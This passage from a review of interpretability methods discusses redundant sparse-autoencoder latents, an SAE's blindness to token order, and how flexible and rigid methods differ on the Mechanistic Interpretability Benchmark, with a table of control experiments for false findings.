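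Latents in the top quarter also had more near-duplicates, which Zhang and Wang define as latents whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In one pair, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" (316 tokens) and the other on possessives such as "whose" (57 tokens), with only 7 tokens in common. Adding either direction to the model's activations still made the same word, "aim", more likely by about the same amount. The model may therefore have a single concept that someone reading only the labels would count as two.

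Near-duplicate latents are not always a fault, though. If 16 latents divide a circle evenly, neighbouring directions are 22.5 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.92. They would count as redundant under Zhang and Wang's measure, although each represents a different part of the circle. The ideal of one latent per concept assumes that concepts are discrete, and researchers must decide what the concepts are before they can measure how far an SAE falls short of that ideal.

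### Assumptions about order

Some assumptions are harder to notice because they concern what a method ignores. An ordinary SAE's training loss adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty computed separately for each activation, so shuffling the activations in the training data would not change the total. The SAE therefore treats the positions in a text as independent, although a text about sport usually stays about sport for many sentences.

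Lamsiyah and colleagues mention two ways to use this order. One is to favour latents that change smoothly over a text. The other, from *Priors in Time* by Lubana and colleagues (2025), is to separate what is predictable from the context and what is new at each position.

An invented example shows what this separation could change. Suppose a model stores the topic on one axis, with +1 for sport and −1 for law, and the type of word on another, with +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Nouns and verbs in texts about sport have the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and those in texts about law have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). An ordinary SAE could use four latents, one pointing at each activation, such as "noun in a text about sport". Only one would be active at a time, with a strength of about 1.41. Separate latents for topic and word type would both have to be active, each with a strength of 1, for a total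 of 2, so the sparsity penalty favours the latents that mix topic and word type.

Now suppose the method first predicts each activation from the earlier ones. In a long text about sport, with nouns and verbs equally common and in random order, the best prediction is (1, 0). Subtracting this leaves (0, 1) for a noun and (0, −1) for a verb. The predictable part contains the topic and the remainder contains the type of word, so the method has separated two properties that the ordinary SAE mixed.

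The new assumption can also fail. If nouns and verbs strictly alternated, the context would predict both properties perfectly, and both would stay mixed in the predictable part. If the topic changed at random with every word, the best prediction would be (0, 0), and the method would do no better than an ordinary SAE. Even a clean separation describes only how the activations vary over a text. Researchers would still have to intervene on the two parts to find out whether the network processes them differently.

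Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis too, and testing it against larger and smaller units. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively on its own. Researchers who looked only for selective neurons would have missed this information.

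### Flexible and rigid methods

A method that assumes as little as possible can be flexible enough to find any structure, including structure that isn't there. For example, unrestricted maps matched an algorithm to networks that had learned nothing. A method restricted to single directions is much less likely to find false structure, but it can't represent a circle as one unit, or digits stored at different magnitudes along one line.

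The choice already affects results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that new methods using nonlinear functions in training were substantially better at finding variables. These methods may have found variables that DAS missed because the model stores them nonlinearly, or the more flexible functions may have computed part of the answer themselves.

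An untrained network could help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a linear method scores 55% on the trained model and a nonlinear one scores 80%. If the nonlinear method also gains 25 points on an untrained copy, the improvement is no evidence that the trained model stores the variable nonlinearly. If it gains only 2 points there, that explanation becomes much more plausible. The comparison isn't perfect, because training also changes how easily a method can tell inputs apart, so researchers would need other controls as well:

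| Possible failure | Control | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The method supplies the structure itself | The same search on an untrained network | It finds the structure there about as well |
| A probe memorizes its examples | Random labels, fixed for each word | It learns them almost as accurately as the real ones |
| A patch works only on the cases used to find it | Interventions with new names, wording and combinations of values | Accuracy drops sharply |
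| A description is too broad | The same description tested on unrelated units | It scores about as well for them |
| The method adds nothing useful | A simple method with the same labels and tuning | It does as well or better |
| The method is too rigid | A more flexible method that passes the controls above | It predicts new interventions much better |

The private test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides part of the third control. For the task with Mary and John, it uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Testing on these would detect a map that had memorized particular names, but not a patch that works through a dormant pathway.

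The last control works only if the more flexible method can represent what the rigid one misses. If both look for flat subspaces, neither will reveal a variable stored as different magnitudes along one line. Researchers could instead plant such a variable by extending Gupta and colleagues' training to fix the shape in which a component stores a variable, as well as which component stores it. They could then check whether a rigid method finds a convincing but wrong direction or finds nothing, which would at least alert them to a problem.
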